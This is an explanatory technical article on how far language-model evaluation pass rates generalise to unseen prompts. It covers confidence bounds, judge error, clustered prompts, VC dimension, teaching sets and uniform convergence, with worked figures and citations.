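# How far evaluation pass rates generalise to unseen prompts: capacity bounds and adversarial prompts

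## What a pass rate on sampled prompts establishes

Developers, regulators and outside testers judge language models largely by evaluations. An evaluator picks a finite set of prompts, runs the model on each, marks every reply as a pass or a fail, and reports the share that passed. The prompts might be school mathematics problems, software bugs to fix, or requests for help with a crime that the model should refuse. People who read the pass rate mostly care about prompts outside the set, since users will type things that no evaluator tried. Statistics, and in particular statistical learning theory, deals with how much the tested prompts can establish about the untested ones. Statistical learning theory developed around the same question for programs that learn from examples.

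The *judge* marks each reply as a pass or a fail. It can be a person, a script that compares the reply with an answer key, or, very often, another language model. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the model and judge together determine a verdict for every possible prompt. This complete assignment of passes and fails is the model's *behaviour*, which can also be described as the set of prompts on which the model fails. An evaluation with n prompts reveals only n of these verdicts, out of a practically unlimited number.

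Predicting how a model will do on untested prompts requires specifying how those prompts arise. A *prompt distribution* gives the probability of each prompt occurring in testing or deployment. For example, picking a request at random from last month's customer traffic defines one. The *true pass rate* is the probability that the model passes a new prompt drawn from a stated distribution. The *observed pass rate* is the share of the n evaluation prompts that the judge marked as passes, and the evaluator uses it to estimate the true pass rate. The same model can have different true pass rates on different distributions, so "this model is 98% safe" has no definite meaning unless the distribution is specified.

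*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this approach to language models by treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Someone who only wants to know how a model does on the benchmark itself doesn't need the larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark itself (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy across the larger population (generalized accuracy). NIST's *New Report*, the notice announcing the publication, includes a comparison on hard science questions in which some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

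Miller assumes that the questions are drawn from a larger population, which is a generous assumption for many benchmarks. People usually write benchmark questions, or collect them from wherever they are easy to find, without any random draw. The mathematics below then applies to an imaginary population of questions the same people might have written, which may be of little interest. It applies to a real population when an evaluator samples at random from a log of actual requests.

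### Hoeffding's bound

Write p for the true pass rate and p̂ for the observed one. Suppose the evaluator settles on a model and a number n, and only then draws n prompts independently from the distribution. As Davenport and Romberg (2017) stress in their lecture notes on learning theory, the observed rate is itself random, because another draw would have produced another figure. Any bound on the gap between p̂ and p therefore has to be a statement about probability. Wassily Hoeffding proved the standard one in 1963, and the course notes *The Bias/Variance Trade-Off* give it for pass-fail outcomes in this form:

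P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

To prove the bound, we score each pass as 1 and each fail as 0, and first bound the probability that the total exceeds its expected value, np, by at least nε. For any positive number s, this happens exactly when exp(s × excess) is at least exp(snε), where the excess is the total minus np. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level, so we only need to bound the mean of exp(s × excess). Because the draws are independent, this mean is a product of n factors, one for each prompt. By Hoeffding's lemma, each factor is at most exp(s²/8) for any score between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snε), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument bounds the probability that the total falls short by at least nε, and adding the two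 bounds gives the factor of 2.

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives a margin of error:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the margin is ±4.3 percentage points. If a model passes 980 of them, its true pass rate is at least 93.7%, at 95% confidence. Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts, and a margin of ±1 point requires about 18,400.

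The 95% describes how often the procedure works. If many evaluators each drew their own 1,000 prompts and reported p̂ ± 4.3 points, at least 95% of their intervals would contain p. The interval from this particular sample may still miss p, and the 95% is not the probability that the model is safe.

The proof assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the draws are independent. The model enters only through p, the number the evaluator is trying to find, so the margin of error does not depend on parameter count, architecture or training data. With the same 1,000 prompts, the margin is ±4.3 points for both a twenty-line script and a network with a trillion parameters. Large, flexible models may fit their data perfectly and then fail on new data, but that concern applies when someone chooses or trains a model using the same data later used to score it. Here the model was fixed before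 the prompts were drawn, so it could not have been fitted to them.

### Exact intervals and the rule of three

Hoeffding's bound has the same width whatever the true pass rate. It must be wide enough for rates near 50%, where results vary a lot from draw to draw, so it is wider than necessary for rates near 100%, where they vary little. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson had already published a sharper method in 1934, which uses exact binomial probabilities for the number of failures in n independent draws. The upper limit of their interval is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would have probability δ/2. The lower limit is the failure rate at which the observed number or more would have probability δ/2. For 20 failures in 1,000 draws, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, while Hoeffding's bound gives a range from zero to 6.3%.

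A clean run, in which every sampled prompt passes, matters most for safety. If the true failure rate is f, then n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence rules out every f for which this probability is below 0.05, which leaves f ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this limit is close to 3/n because −ln 0.05 is about 3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,000 prompts produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

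*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different formula for a run with no failures, 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n), because it splits δ between the two ends of an interval. For the same 1,000 prompts, this gives an upper limit of 0.37% instead of 0.3%. An evaluator who planned from the start to report only an upper limit can use 0.3%, but one who would have reported a two-sided interval if there had been failures should use 0.37%.

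| Prompts | Hoeffding margin (95%, two-sided) | Upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.030% |
| 3,000,000 | ±0.08 points | 0.0001% |

The right-hand column shrinks as 1/n, much faster than the middle one. Even so, we need about 3 million prompts with no failures to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. A single failure in that many prompts would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in a million.

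Medicine also uses this rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the rule's first discussion in medical journals to 1975 and notes that regulators expect companies to apply it when a suspected side effect never appeared in trials. The review also notes that the rule can suggest a higher frequency for an unobserved effect than the effect really has. This can happen because the rule gives an upper bound. The data can't exclude a failure rate of 0.3%, but the true rate may be far lower, or zero.

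Most published error bars for language models use the normal approximation, which Miller recommends, rather than Hoeffding or Clopper–Pearson. The standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p̂. For 980 passes in 1,000, this gives ±0.9 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula breaks down on the small, costly benchmarks that are now common. If a model passes all 20 prompts in a test, for example, the error bar has zero width, even though the model could still fail on other prompts. In their simulations of thousands of small evaluations with known true pass rates, the nominal 95% intervals at 100 prompts contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

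Bowyer and colleagues would replace the normal approximation with Wilson's interval (a corrected version of it) or a simple Bayesian one, and they regard Clopper–Pearson as wider than necessary. The choice hardly matters when a run has no failures. With 1,000 prompts, the two-sided upper limits are then 0.38% for Wilson and 0.37% for both Clopper–Pearson and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. The paper's main simulation draws true pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so its coverage figures average over models most of which fail often. Clopper–Pearson's coverage is at least the nominal level at every true rate, including the very low failure rates that matter for safety claims, and that seems worth a little extra width.

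### When the same prompt can get different replies

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may pass on one run and fail on another. The bounds still hold if we treat the random numbers behind a reply as part of the prompt, because the model and judge then determine a single verdict for each input. The true pass rate becomes an average over both prompts and the model's randomness, and one fresh reply to each of n independent prompts still satisfies Hoeffding's conditions.

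Collecting several replies per prompt reduces the variance of the observed pass rate, but only to a limit. Miller splits this variance into a part that comes from which questions the evaluator drew and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers. Only the second part shrinks with repetition. In his worked example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. An evaluator who collects ten replies to each of 1,000 prompts still has only 1,000 independent draws, so the sample size in the formula should be 1,000, not 10,000. Miller also warns against lowering the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its choices are, just to get steadier scores, since that changes the behaviour being measured.

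Averages over prompts can also hide a single very dangerous prompt. For such a prompt, Nazeri and colleagues bound the probability that the model ever gives a harmful reply. They start with the obvious method of sampling many replies and computing a Clopper–Pearson interval. A well-trained model's sampled replies are usually all harmless, so the interval's lower limit is zero and the evaluator can't tell whether a harmful reply is rare or impossible.

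Their alternative uses the fact that a language model assigns an explicit probability to each next token (a word or fragment of a word). All possible replies form a tree, and the probability of any partial reply is the product of the probabilities along its branch. They define harm so that once a partial reply is harmful, every continuation is harmful too. The probability of reaching a harmful partial reply is therefore a lower bound on the total probability of harm, and adding the probabilities of separate harmful branches raises that bound. To find these branches quickly, the search favours those whose internal activations in the model resemble those of known harmful replies. If this resemblance is a poor guide, the bound will be lower but still valid. The bound is *sound*, meaning that it holds with certainty, with no failure probability δ.

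In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive and used a word list to judge whether replies were harmful. On a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling at temperature 1.0 produced no harmful replies, giving a range of zero to about 5% for the probability of one. The tree search proved that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million. If the true probability were no higher than that, ordinary sampling would need over two million replies on average to produce one harmful reply. The tree search can therefore refute a claim that a harmful reply is impossible, but only for one prompt and as judged by a rather crude word list. It gives no upper limit on the probability, which still has to come from sampling. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions over prompts to future work.

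### When prompts resemble each other

Hoeffding's proof relies on independence, which real benchmarks often lack. A multilingual test contains the same question in many languages, and a reading test has a dozen questions about one passage. If the model misunderstands the passage, it may get all dozen wrong, and those dozen verdicts carry little more information than one.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between scores within each group. On results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error for the reading test DROP was 3.05 times the naive one. Because variance is the square of the standard error, DROP was about as informative as a test with one ninth as many independent questions. The ratio was 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test, so the effect of clustering depends heavily on the benchmark.

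*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect more directly. It used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many variants of each mathematics template by changing names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and had a small mathematics model answer them. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants each of ten templates. The usual error bars stayed the same width, and the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

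Survey statisticians calculate this with a formula called the design effect. If there are m prompts per source and results on prompts from the same source have correlation ρ, the variance of the pass rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent prompts. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic. With ten variants per template, the factor is 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, ρ was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as roughly 26 random ones.

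Corrections of this kind need an estimate of ρ, and a test with few sources can't estimate it well from its own data. Qiu found that resampling whole templates within the evaluated set still left coverage at 85% with ten templates, whereas widening the intervals with a ρ from separate pilot data brought it close to 95%. An evaluator who would rather assume nothing about ρ can use Hoeffding's inequality, counting each independently drawn template as one draw with its average score as the outcome. For ten templates of equal size, this gives a worst-case margin of ±43 points. Counting templates instead of prompts also weakens the rule of three, so 1,000 clean prompts from 50 templates guarantee a failure rate below 5.8% rather than below 0.3%.

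### When the judge makes mistakes

All the bounds so far apply to the rate at which the *judge* returns a pass. If the judge is wrong, sampling more prompts only narrows the interval around an incorrect pass rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the size of the error. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge passes a reply that deserves it, and q₀ the probability that it fails a reply that deserves to fail. If a share θ of replies truly deserve a pass, the judge will on average pass a share

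(q₀ + q₁ − 1)·θ + (1 − q₀)

In Lee and colleagues' example, the judge has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. A model with a true pass rate θ of 50% will score 60% on average, and one with a true rate of 90% will score 84%. Scores are too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. Solving the expression for θ corrects this bias if q₀ and q₁ are known. Lee and colleagues estimate both from a calibration set that humans have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. With that judge and a raw score of 30%, they need about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even with unlimited test prompts.

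A judge's error rates can differ depending on which model it grades, so rates measured on one model should not be reused for every other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from biology questions, where one large model acting as judge had a q₀ + q₁ − 1 of 0.38 when grading one model's answers and 0.09 when grading another's. This quantity is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are uninformative. The correction for judge error divides by it, so a weak judge magnifies every error in the calibration. In the worse of the paper's two case studies, a comparison that shared one calibration between two models produced a high-confidence result in favour of the wrong model.

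The problem is worse when a run is clean. Suppose the judge catches 70% of real failures and flags nothing in 1,000 independent prompts. The rate of flagged replies is below 0.3%, so the true failure rate is below 0.3/0.7, or 0.43%. That bound is only modestly looser, but it depends on the 70%, which has to be estimated from real failures, and a clean run supplies none. The evaluator has to borrow failures from other models, which is the kind of reuse Fiedler warns about, and a type of failure that the judge never recognises would go unnoticed however many prompts were sampled. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, presents the rule of three with the same caution, that reviewers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked before they draw conclusions from zero events.

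### What has to hold for the guarantee

Given independent prompts and a trustworthy judge, the guarantee for a single model still rests on three conditions.

The model must be fixed before the evaluation prompts are drawn. *My first error bound (and why it is useless)*, a teaching page from the French computing laboratory LORIA, explains this for classifiers: the bound applies to a function chosen in advance, not to one that a learning algorithm returns after seeing the data. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised the 1,000 evaluation prompts with their correct answers and fails everywhere else scores 100%, though its true pass rate could be close to zero. Milder versions arise when a developer tries a change, looks at the score and then tries another change on the same prompts, a practice known as adaptive reuse.

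A 95% guarantee also covers only one claim. Each interval has up to a 5% chance of error, so a report with separate intervals for 40 categories of harm can be expected to contain up to two that miss the true pass rate, even if every evaluation was done correctly. Choosing the best of several models, or the most favourable of several pass criteria, can also raise the chance of error above 5%. A guarantee that covers every candidate at once is called uniform convergence, and its bound depends on the capacity of the class of models.

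Finally, the guarantee holds only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts. Three million requests sampled from last year's customer traffic, with no failures, support a failure rate below one in a million for requests like last year's. If the users change, or the same users find new things to ask, p changes, and the old sample gives no guarantee about its new value.

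## How many behaviours a fixed prompt set can tell apart

To extend the guarantee from one model to many, we have to count the different results those models could produce on the same prompts. On n fixed prompts, each behaviour produces a list of n passes and fails, called its *pass-fail pattern*. Each prompt has two possible verdicts, so there are 2ⁿ possible patterns.

The n prompts sort all behaviours into groups that produce the same pattern of verdicts. Two behaviours in the same group may differ on any number of other prompts, but an evaluator who has only these n verdicts can't tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a version of this definition that also covers random replies, in which two hypotheses about a model are behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation if they assign the same probability to every possible set of results.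 The evaluation can then at best identify the model's group.

If only a million prompts existed and the evaluator tested 1,000 of them, each group would contain 2^999,000 behaviours, because each of the 999,000 untested prompts could either pass or fail. Exactly half of the behaviours in each group would pass any given untested prompt. Unless the evaluator can rule out some behaviours in advance, they can't infer anything about the verdict on a particular untested prompt from the tested verdicts. Hoeffding's bound is consistent with this, since it relies on the random draw of prompts and limits only the overall failure rate, not which prompts fail.

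*One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests that change a model's input in a controlled way and check how its answers change. The tests could not distinguish any of three models that take video and text from the same model instructed to ignore the video. The paper also proves that a sharper version of one such test never substitutes for an independent test. Similarly, adding prompts to an evaluation separates more behaviours only if some behaviours that agreed on the old prompts disagree on the new ones.

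### The growth function and the VC dimension

A *model class* is the set of behaviours that the models under consideration could have. A restricted class may produce far fewer than 2ⁿ patterns. The number also depends on which prompts the evaluator picks, so in 1971 the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis defined the *growth function* as the largest number of different patterns that the class can produce on any choice of n prompts.

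In a simple example, every prompt has a severity score, and each model in the class passes every prompt up to some severity and fails every prompt above it. If we order n prompts of different severities from least to most severe, every pattern is a run of passes followed by a run of fails. The changeover point has n + 1 possible positions, so a thousand prompts give 1,001 patterns, whereas unrestricted behaviours give 2^1000, or about 10^301.

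Now suppose that each model fails on prompts whose length lies in some interval and passes the rest. If n prompts of different lengths are sorted by length, any failures form a single run. There are n(n + 1)/2 possible runs, plus the pattern with no failures, so there are 500,501 possible patterns for 1,000 prompts.

Half-spaces extend the idea to several scores at once. If each prompt has two scores, say x₁ for severity and x₂ for length, it is a point in a plane, and a model might fail every prompt on one side of a straight line. Vapnik and Chervonenkis considered rules of the form "fail if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ 1" and treated each rule as a point, (w₁, w₂), in a second plane. In that plane, each prompt is a line that separates the rules that fail it from the rules that pass it. Two rules give the same pattern of passes and failures exactly when no line separates them, so each region between the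 lines corresponds to one pattern. The jth line crosses at most j − 1 earlier lines and so adds at most j regions. The total for n prompts is therefore at most 1 + n(n + 1)/2, which is again 500,501 for 1,000 prompts. Rules of this form always pass a prompt with both scores at zero. Without that restriction, half-planes can produce n² − n + 2 patterns, or 999,002 for 1,000 prompts.

A class *shatters* a set of n prompts if it can produce all 2ⁿ patterns on that set. The *VC dimension* d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest prompt set the class can shatter. It is infinite if the class can shatter arbitrarily large sets.

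- Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single prompt, but with two prompts no threshold fails the milder one and passes the more severe one.
- Intervals have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the shortest and longest of three prompts but leaves out the middle one.
- Half-planes have VC dimension 3. They shatter the corners of any triangle. With four points, either one lies within the triangle of the other three, so no line isolates it, or the four form a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

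Half-planes can't shatter three points on a straight line, but this doesn't lower their VC dimension, because they need to shatter only one set of that size. Skalse (2023), in *VC Theory Overview*, gives the general rule that half-spaces have VC dimension D + 1, where D is the number of scores per prompt.

Skalse's examples also include the convex regions, a class with infinite VC dimension. In the plane, we can place any number of prompts on a circle and pick any subset of them. The polygon with that subset as its corners contains those prompts and no others, so convex regions shatter sets of every size. A finite class has a finite VC dimension, because shattering d prompts takes 2^d different behaviours. A class of a million behaviours therefore has a VC dimension of at most 19.

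On a shattered set, verdicts on some prompts don't help predict verdicts on the others. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, proves this for any method of prediction. Suppose a class shatters 2,000 prompts, and an evaluator sees the verdicts on 1,000 random draws from them and tries to predict all 2,000. If coin flips decide the verdicts, every set of verdicts they can produce matches some behaviour in the class. At least half of the prompts remain unseen, and any prediction about an unseen prompt is wrong half the time, so the average error is at least a quarter. Some behaviour in the class must therefore produce an expected error of at least a quarter. Sutherland deduces that, for this behaviour, the predictions are wrong on more than an eighth of the prompts with probability at least 1/7.

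The same 1,000 draws would still estimate the model's pass rate on the 2,000 prompts to within 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Estimating a pass rate is much easier than predicting individual verdicts. Sutherland also cautions against reading too much into the theorem, since real-world labels aren't coin flips and some prediction methods do work better than others.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

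The VC dimension is a single number, but it limits the growth function at every n. If a class has VC dimension d, then on any n prompts it produces at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

patterns, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published this lemma independently in 1972, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis had published it slightly earlier.

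A short proof uses a stronger claim, due to Alain Pajor, that any collection of different patterns shatters at least as many subsets of the prompts as it has patterns. The count includes the empty subset, which even a single pattern shatters, because there is only one way to give no verdicts. The proof of Pajor's claim is by induction on the number of patterns.

1. A single pattern shatters the empty subset, so the claim holds for one pattern.
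2. If there are two or more patterns, they disagree on some prompt q. Split them into a patterns that fail q and b patterns that pass it. Both parts are smaller than the whole collection, so we can assume that the failing part shatters at least a subsets and the passing part at least b.
3. None of these subsets contains q, because all the patterns in one part have the same verdict on q.
4. Suppose only one part shatters a subset T. The whole collection shatters T too, so T adds one to both counts.
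5. Suppose both parts shatter T. Then T adds two to the sum of the parts' counts. The whole collection shatters T, and it also shatters T with q added, since the failing part supplies every pattern on T with a fail on q and the passing part supplies every pattern on T with a pass on q. That is again two subsets.
6. The whole collection therefore shatters at least a + b subsets, which is its number of patterns.

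A class with VC dimension d shatters no subset with more than d prompts. The sum above counts all subsets with d prompts or fewer, so the class can't have more patterns than that, which proves the lemma. As a check, thresholds on three prompts give four patterns and shatter exactly four subsets: the empty set and the three single prompts.

For n > d, the sum is at most (en/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718. This simpler expression is often more convenient. The teaching page *Sauer's Lemma* derives it by multiplying the ith term by (n/d)^(d−i), which is at least 1, and extending the sum to all n + 1 terms. By the binomial theorem, the result is (n/d)^d × (1 + d/n)ⁿ, and the last factor is at most e^d.

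With n = 1,000 and d = 10, the lemma allows at most about 2.7 × 10²³ patterns, and the simpler expression gives 2.2 × 10²⁴. Both are tiny fractions of the 2^1000 unrestricted patterns. Specifying one of 2.7 × 10²³ patterns takes 78 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for an arbitrary pattern on 1,000 prompts. Doubling the number of prompts multiplies the lemma's limit by roughly a thousand but squares the number of unrestricted patterns. The growth function of any class either equals 2ⁿ for every n or, beyond some point, grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

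| Model class | VC dimension | Most patterns on 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on one score | 1 | 1,001 |
| Intervals on one score | 2 | 500,501 |
| Half-planes on two scores | 3 | 999,002 |
| At most ten failures among all possible prompts | 10 | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| All behaviours | infinite | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

Thresholds and intervals reach the lemma's limit. So does the class of models that fail on at most ten of all possible prompts, since it can produce every pattern with ten or fewer failures and no others. Half-planes produce far fewer patterns than their limit of about 167 million, so the limit given by the VC dimension can greatly overstate the number of patterns.

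All of these reductions depend on the model class, which the evaluator has to assume. The thousand verdicts may refute the assumption that a model has a severity threshold, for instance if the model fails a mild prompt and passes a severe one, but they can't prove it. Error bounds that cover every model in a class at once use the growth function as the effective number of models, so they also depend on the assumed class.

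### What the pass rate leaves out

Published evaluations often report a pass rate without listing which prompts the model failed. On n prompts the pass rate has only n + 1 possible values, so it sorts behaviours into at most n + 1 groups. On 1,000 prompts, about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ different patterns of passes and failures have exactly 20 failures, and all of them give a pass rate of 98%. Two models with that score may fail on entirely different sets of 20 prompts, so replacing one with the other could change 40 verdicts without changing the score.

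Santos-Grueiro's definition of equivalence can compare full transcripts or just summary scores, so two models can be equivalent when judged by their scores even if their transcripts clearly differ.

Whether the pass rate determines which prompts failed depends on the model class. With severity thresholds it does, because 20 failures must be the 20 most severe prompts. With length intervals, the 20 failures must be consecutive when the prompts are sorted by length, which leaves 981 possible patterns.

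If the prompts are independent draws from one distribution, the positions of the failures add no information about the true pass rate, because all patterns with 20 failures are equally likely whatever that rate is. But the positions matter for checking whether two models share the same weaknesses, or whether the failures all come from one template.

### How many prompts separate a list of behaviours

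Suppose instead that an evaluator has a list of N behaviours and wants a prompt set on which no two of them have the same pattern. *Separation with restricted families of sets* (Lángi, Naszódi and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this problem with a computer that has one virus from a known list. Each test detects some of the viruses, and a set of tests can identify any virus on the list only if every two viruses differ on at least one test.

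Since n prompts can produce only 2ⁿ patterns of passes and failures, telling N behaviours apart takes at least log₂ N prompts. For a million behaviours, the minimum is 20. An evaluator could reach it by numbering the behaviours in binary and finding a prompt for each digit that a behaviour fails if the digit is 1 and passes if it is 0, but such prompts may not exist.

Random prompts need no such design, as long as the behaviours are different enough. Suppose every two behaviours on the list differ on at least a share ε of prompts, measured by the prompt distribution. One random prompt fails to separate a given pair with probability at most 1 − ε, so n independent prompts all fail to separate it with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs. The probability that any pair remains unseparated is therefore below (N²/2)·exp(−εn), and this is less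 than δ if

n ≥ (2 ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

About 3,000 random prompts are enough to tell apart a million behaviours when ε = 1% and δ = 0.05. Lángi and colleagues apply the same argument to conditions more general than separating pairs.

The number of behaviours has little effect on this figure. About 5,800 prompts are enough for a trillion behaviours instead of a million. The share of prompts on which behaviours differ matters far more. If every two of the million behaviours differed on half of all prompts, 44 random prompts would be enough, about twice the minimum. If two behaviours differ on one prompt in a million, a 95% chance of separating just that pair requires about 3 million random prompts, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

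A low VC dimension makes behaviours harder to separate, because it limits the number of patterns. *Bounding the order of a graph using its diameter and metric dimension* (2016) includes a bound which, applied to prompts, means that n prompts can separate at most n^d + 1 behaviours from a class with VC dimension d. Severity thresholds have VC dimension 1, so separating a million of them takes at least 999,999 prompts, one between each threshold and the next. The figure of 3,000 random prompts is consistent with this because it applies to behaviours that differ from each other on at least 1% of prompts, and at most 101 thresholds can differ by that much.

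Lángi and colleagues prove a related result for when only some prompts are available. Each available prompt corresponds to the set of behaviours that fail it. If these sets have VC dimension d and there are infinitely many behaviours to choose from, some selection of N behaviours needs at least (N − 1)/d prompts to tell them apart. With d = 10, some selection of a million behaviours needs at least 100,000 prompts, even though 20 prompts have enough pass/fail patterns to give each behaviour its own.

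These figures are for prompt sets fixed in advance. An evaluator who chooses each prompt after seeing the previous verdict can find one threshold among a million with 20 prompts by testing the middle of the remaining range each time.

### Teaching sets

An evaluator may want prompts that distinguish one particular behaviour from every other behaviour in the class. Learning theorists call such a prompt set a *teaching set*, because a teacher could use the prompts and their verdicts to convey the behaviour to a student who knows the class. For a severity threshold, two prompts are enough, one just below the threshold and one just above it. Unlike a set that separates the whole class, a teaching set may be different for each behaviour.

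Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the *teaching dimension* of a class as the number of prompts needed to identify its hardest behaviour when the teacher chooses the smallest possible set for each behaviour. They show that finding this smallest set is a set-cover problem, because each prompt rules out the rivals that disagree with the target on it, and the chosen prompts must together rule out every rival. No known efficient algorithm solves every set-cover problem exactly.

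A small VC dimension doesn't guarantee a small teaching set. Goldman and Kearns prove this with a class that contains one behaviour that passes every prompt and, for each prompt, one behaviour that fails only that prompt. No behaviour in the class fails two prompts, so the class can't shatter any pair and its VC dimension is 1. A single failure is enough to identify any of the imperfect behaviours, but the evaluator has to test every prompt to identify the perfect one, because each pass rules out only one other behaviour. With a million prompts, the teaching set for the perfect behaviour contains all million, and removing that behaviour from the class would reduce the teaching dimension to 1.

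This example is awkward for safety evaluation because the behaviour an evaluator would most like to confirm is the hardest to confirm. Each imperfect alternative fails on one prompt in a million. That failure hardly affects an average over evenly distributed prompts, but it would matter a great deal if an adversary could find the failing prompt.

The teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. Goldman and Kearns construct a class in which each behaviour has an identifying prompt that only it fails. They then add a few prompts on which the class produces every possible pattern of passes and failures, which makes the VC dimension as large as a class of that size allows. The teaching dimension is still 1, because each behaviour's identifying prompt is a complete teaching set.

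The VC dimension does limit the size of the teaching set for the *easiest* behaviour in a finite class, but a halving argument gives a limit that doesn't depend on it. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes this argument as the starting point for later bounds. If we choose a prompt on which the remaining behaviours disagree and keep the smaller group, we remove at least half of them. When we repeat this until one behaviour is left, the chosen prompts form a teaching set for that behaviour. In a class of a million behaviours, this set has at most 19 prompts.

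In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017) replaced this logarithm with a bound of about 39d², which depends only on d. For d = 10 the bound is roughly 3,900 prompts, so it improves on halving only for classes with more than about 2^3900 behaviours. Learning theorists conjecture that a constant times d is enough. In *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025) describe the conjecture as open and show why the usual approach has not settled it. That approach builds a teaching set by repeatedly adding the few prompts and verdicts that leave the fewest behaviours. They construct classes on which it produces unnecessarily large teaching sets unless the number of prompts added at each step is a large enough multiple of d. They also note that the smallest teaching set for the average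 behaviour in a class has no bound that depends only on d.

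## Guarantees that hold for every model in a class at once

If an evaluator tests ten models on the same 1,000 prompts and reports ±4.3 points for each, the chance that at least one interval misses the true pass rate could be as high as 50%. This limit comes from the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For k models fixed before anyone draws the prompts, the union bound and Hoeffding's bound together give

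P(|p̂ − p| > ε for at least one model) ≤ 2k·exp(−2nε²)

so the margin that covers all k models at once is

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

The number of models has little effect on the margin, because only its logarithm enters the formula. With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the margin is ±5.5 points for ten models and ±9.4 for a million. Keeping it at ±4.3 points for a million models would take about 4,750 prompts. When a model passes every prompt, the upper bound on its failure rate changes from 3/n (the rule of three) to ln(k/δ)/n, for k models and confidence 1 − δ. If any of the million models passes all 1,000 prompts, its failure rate is below 1.7%, compared with 0.3% for a single model.

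The union bound assumes nothing about how the models are related, so they can be tested on the same prompts and even be near-copies of each other. It also allows the evaluator to choose a model after seeing the scores. If every observed pass rate is within ε of the true one, the model with the highest score has a true pass rate at most 2ε below that of the best model, since its own score is at most ε too high and the best model's score is at most ε too low. The union bound also applies to a report on 40 categories of harm. With 1,000 prompts in each category, widening the intervals from ±4.3 to ±6.1 points makes all 40 hold together at 95% confidence.

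### Infinite classes and the imaginary second sample

A class with even one continuous parameter, such as a severity threshold, contains infinitely many models, so the union bound gives no limit. But most of the terms in the bound's sum are redundant. Two thresholds that differ only in the tenth decimal place will almost always produce the same verdicts, so their observed rates will be off by nearly the same amount.

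The growth function Π(n), the largest number of pass-fail patterns the class can produce on n prompts, can't directly replace k. The observed rate depends only on the pattern, but the true rate also depends on verdicts outside the sample, so models with the same pattern can have different true rates. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) solves this problem by comparing the observed rate with the rate on a second sample of n prompts instead of with the true rate. The second sample is used only in the proof, so nobody has to draw it.

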